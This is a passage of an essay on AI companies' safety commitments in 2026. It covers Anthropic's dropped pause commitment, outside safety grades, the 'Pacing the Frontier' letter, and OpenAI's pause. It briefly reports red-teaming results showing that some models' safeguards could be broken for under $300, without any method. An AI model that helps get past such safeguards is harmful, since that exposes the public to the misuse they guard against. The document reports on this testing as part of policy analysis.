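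According to GovAI, Anthropic mainly argued that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped and the others didn't, it argued, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective protections, if it can do so at a similar cost.

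Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says he wanted these policies to push companies to build better protections and to give legislators something to copy. He says their purpose was never to get one company to pause voluntarily. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

Karnofsky also says that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Staff knew that if they declared a model dangerous enough, the company might have to stop, which would greatly harm the company and do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not reached that point, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

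This argument is candid and worrying, because it means commercial pressure affected the people who measured the danger. Under the new policy, they can report a high risk without triggering a halt. They should therefore report risks more honestly, but their reports will have less effect.

Many critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Ulysses was bound to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when they chose their careers. A third complained that few people had mentioned the money at stake, and wrote that Anthropic's chief executive,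 Dario Amodei, stood to become a billionaire when the company went public and that Karnofsky stood to gain through his marriage.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also thought people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change drastically. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky may therefore be a reliable source on his own intentions but not on what the company's staff told people.

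GovAI's researchers initially disliked the change but later accepted most of it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. But they accept that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that it had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. They also suggest promises Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice and without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

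Even if Karnofsky is right that the company had good reasons to abandon its commitment, the critics are right to object to the broken promise, because the company still owes something to the people who relied on it. The reversal also makes other voluntary commitments less reassuring, including OpenAI's assurance that it would change its deployment plans if they began to fuel an unsafe race.

Anthropic was still careful after dropping its pause commitment. Six weeks later, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, which the commitment would not have required. A company's leaders may matter more than its written promises, but that would be reassuring only while the same people are in charge and want the same things.

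### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute published its latest ratings in July 2026. It collected public documents, test results and news reports on nine companies and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the area scores, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

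| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column covers a company's plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, the industry's worst area. Anthropic got the best grade for its safety framework, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

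These grades are informed opinions, not measurements. The institute could not verify what the companies told it, and a company that publishes little will score badly even if it is careful in private. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the ratings penalise open-weight models, to which customers can add their own safeguards. The large gap between the top three and the bottom three companies probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not.

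OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing of its models finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers, who received their evidence in early June, criticized this for leaving the risks of internal use largely unassessed. The Hugging Face breach, which began inside OpenAI, came to light the following month.

The research organisation FAR.AI produced a narrower rating that relied less on opinion. It tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get past the safeguards of four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. The companies behind the two more secure models were competing with each other the hardest, so competition evidently doesn't prevent good safeguards. A lack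 of money doesn't explain Gemini's weaker safeguards either, since Google is wealthy. But an attacker can choose the least secure model on the market, so the best safeguards protect the public less than the ratings might suggest.

Companies also appear to have less time for testing than they once did. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some safety testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra in 2026. Better tools may let testers do more in a day, but a few days of testing will still miss failures that take weeks to find.

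### The letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

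The frontier lab employees signed the open letter as individuals and asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to control the pace.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief in the industry that no company can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. So two companies in that position should welcome an agreement to slow down if each can check that the other is complying.

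Karnofsky doubts that this describes the AI industry. If a company would rather race than have everyone slow down, it has no reason to sign an agreement, and only a government could hold it back. The letter makes sense either way, since governments would need much the same tools to enforce a rule as companies would need to verify an agreement.

The letter also shows how much premise 4 now depends on other people. In 2023 OpenAI wrote about what it would do if deployment became too dangerous. By 2026 the leaders of several companies were saying they would slow down substantially only if others did too. The Future of Life Institute observes that none of the companies has committed to slowing down first, and that their proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause.

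A company that believes it can't stop alone should want a law that stops everyone, and backing such a law is a greater commitment than signing a letter. The institute's reviewers criticized OpenAI for opposing California's law on frontier models, and GovAI thinks Anthropic has lobbied for regulation less than it should by its own argument.

### Safety and "unfettered growth"

OpenAI's job advertisement ranks safety above "unfettered growth". Taken literally, this standard is easy to meet, because any limit on growth satisfies it. OpenAI has accepted several limits by delaying Astra, holding back its largest training run, and choosing not to bill customers for the extra monitoring.

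Sam Altman set a higher standard in August when he said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". OpenAI's record doesn't yet show that it meets that standard. The company continued its product work throughout the pause and launched a flagship model within a week of ending the longest part of it. Its rules let it relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones, and let its chief executive overrule its safety advisers.

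Holding back a finished model for months while customers left for a rival's would be a better test of OpenAI's caution. When it paused in the summer, it was about to launch what it considered the best model in the world. By December its revenue had reportedly been flat for two months, so a similar pause would be harder to afford.
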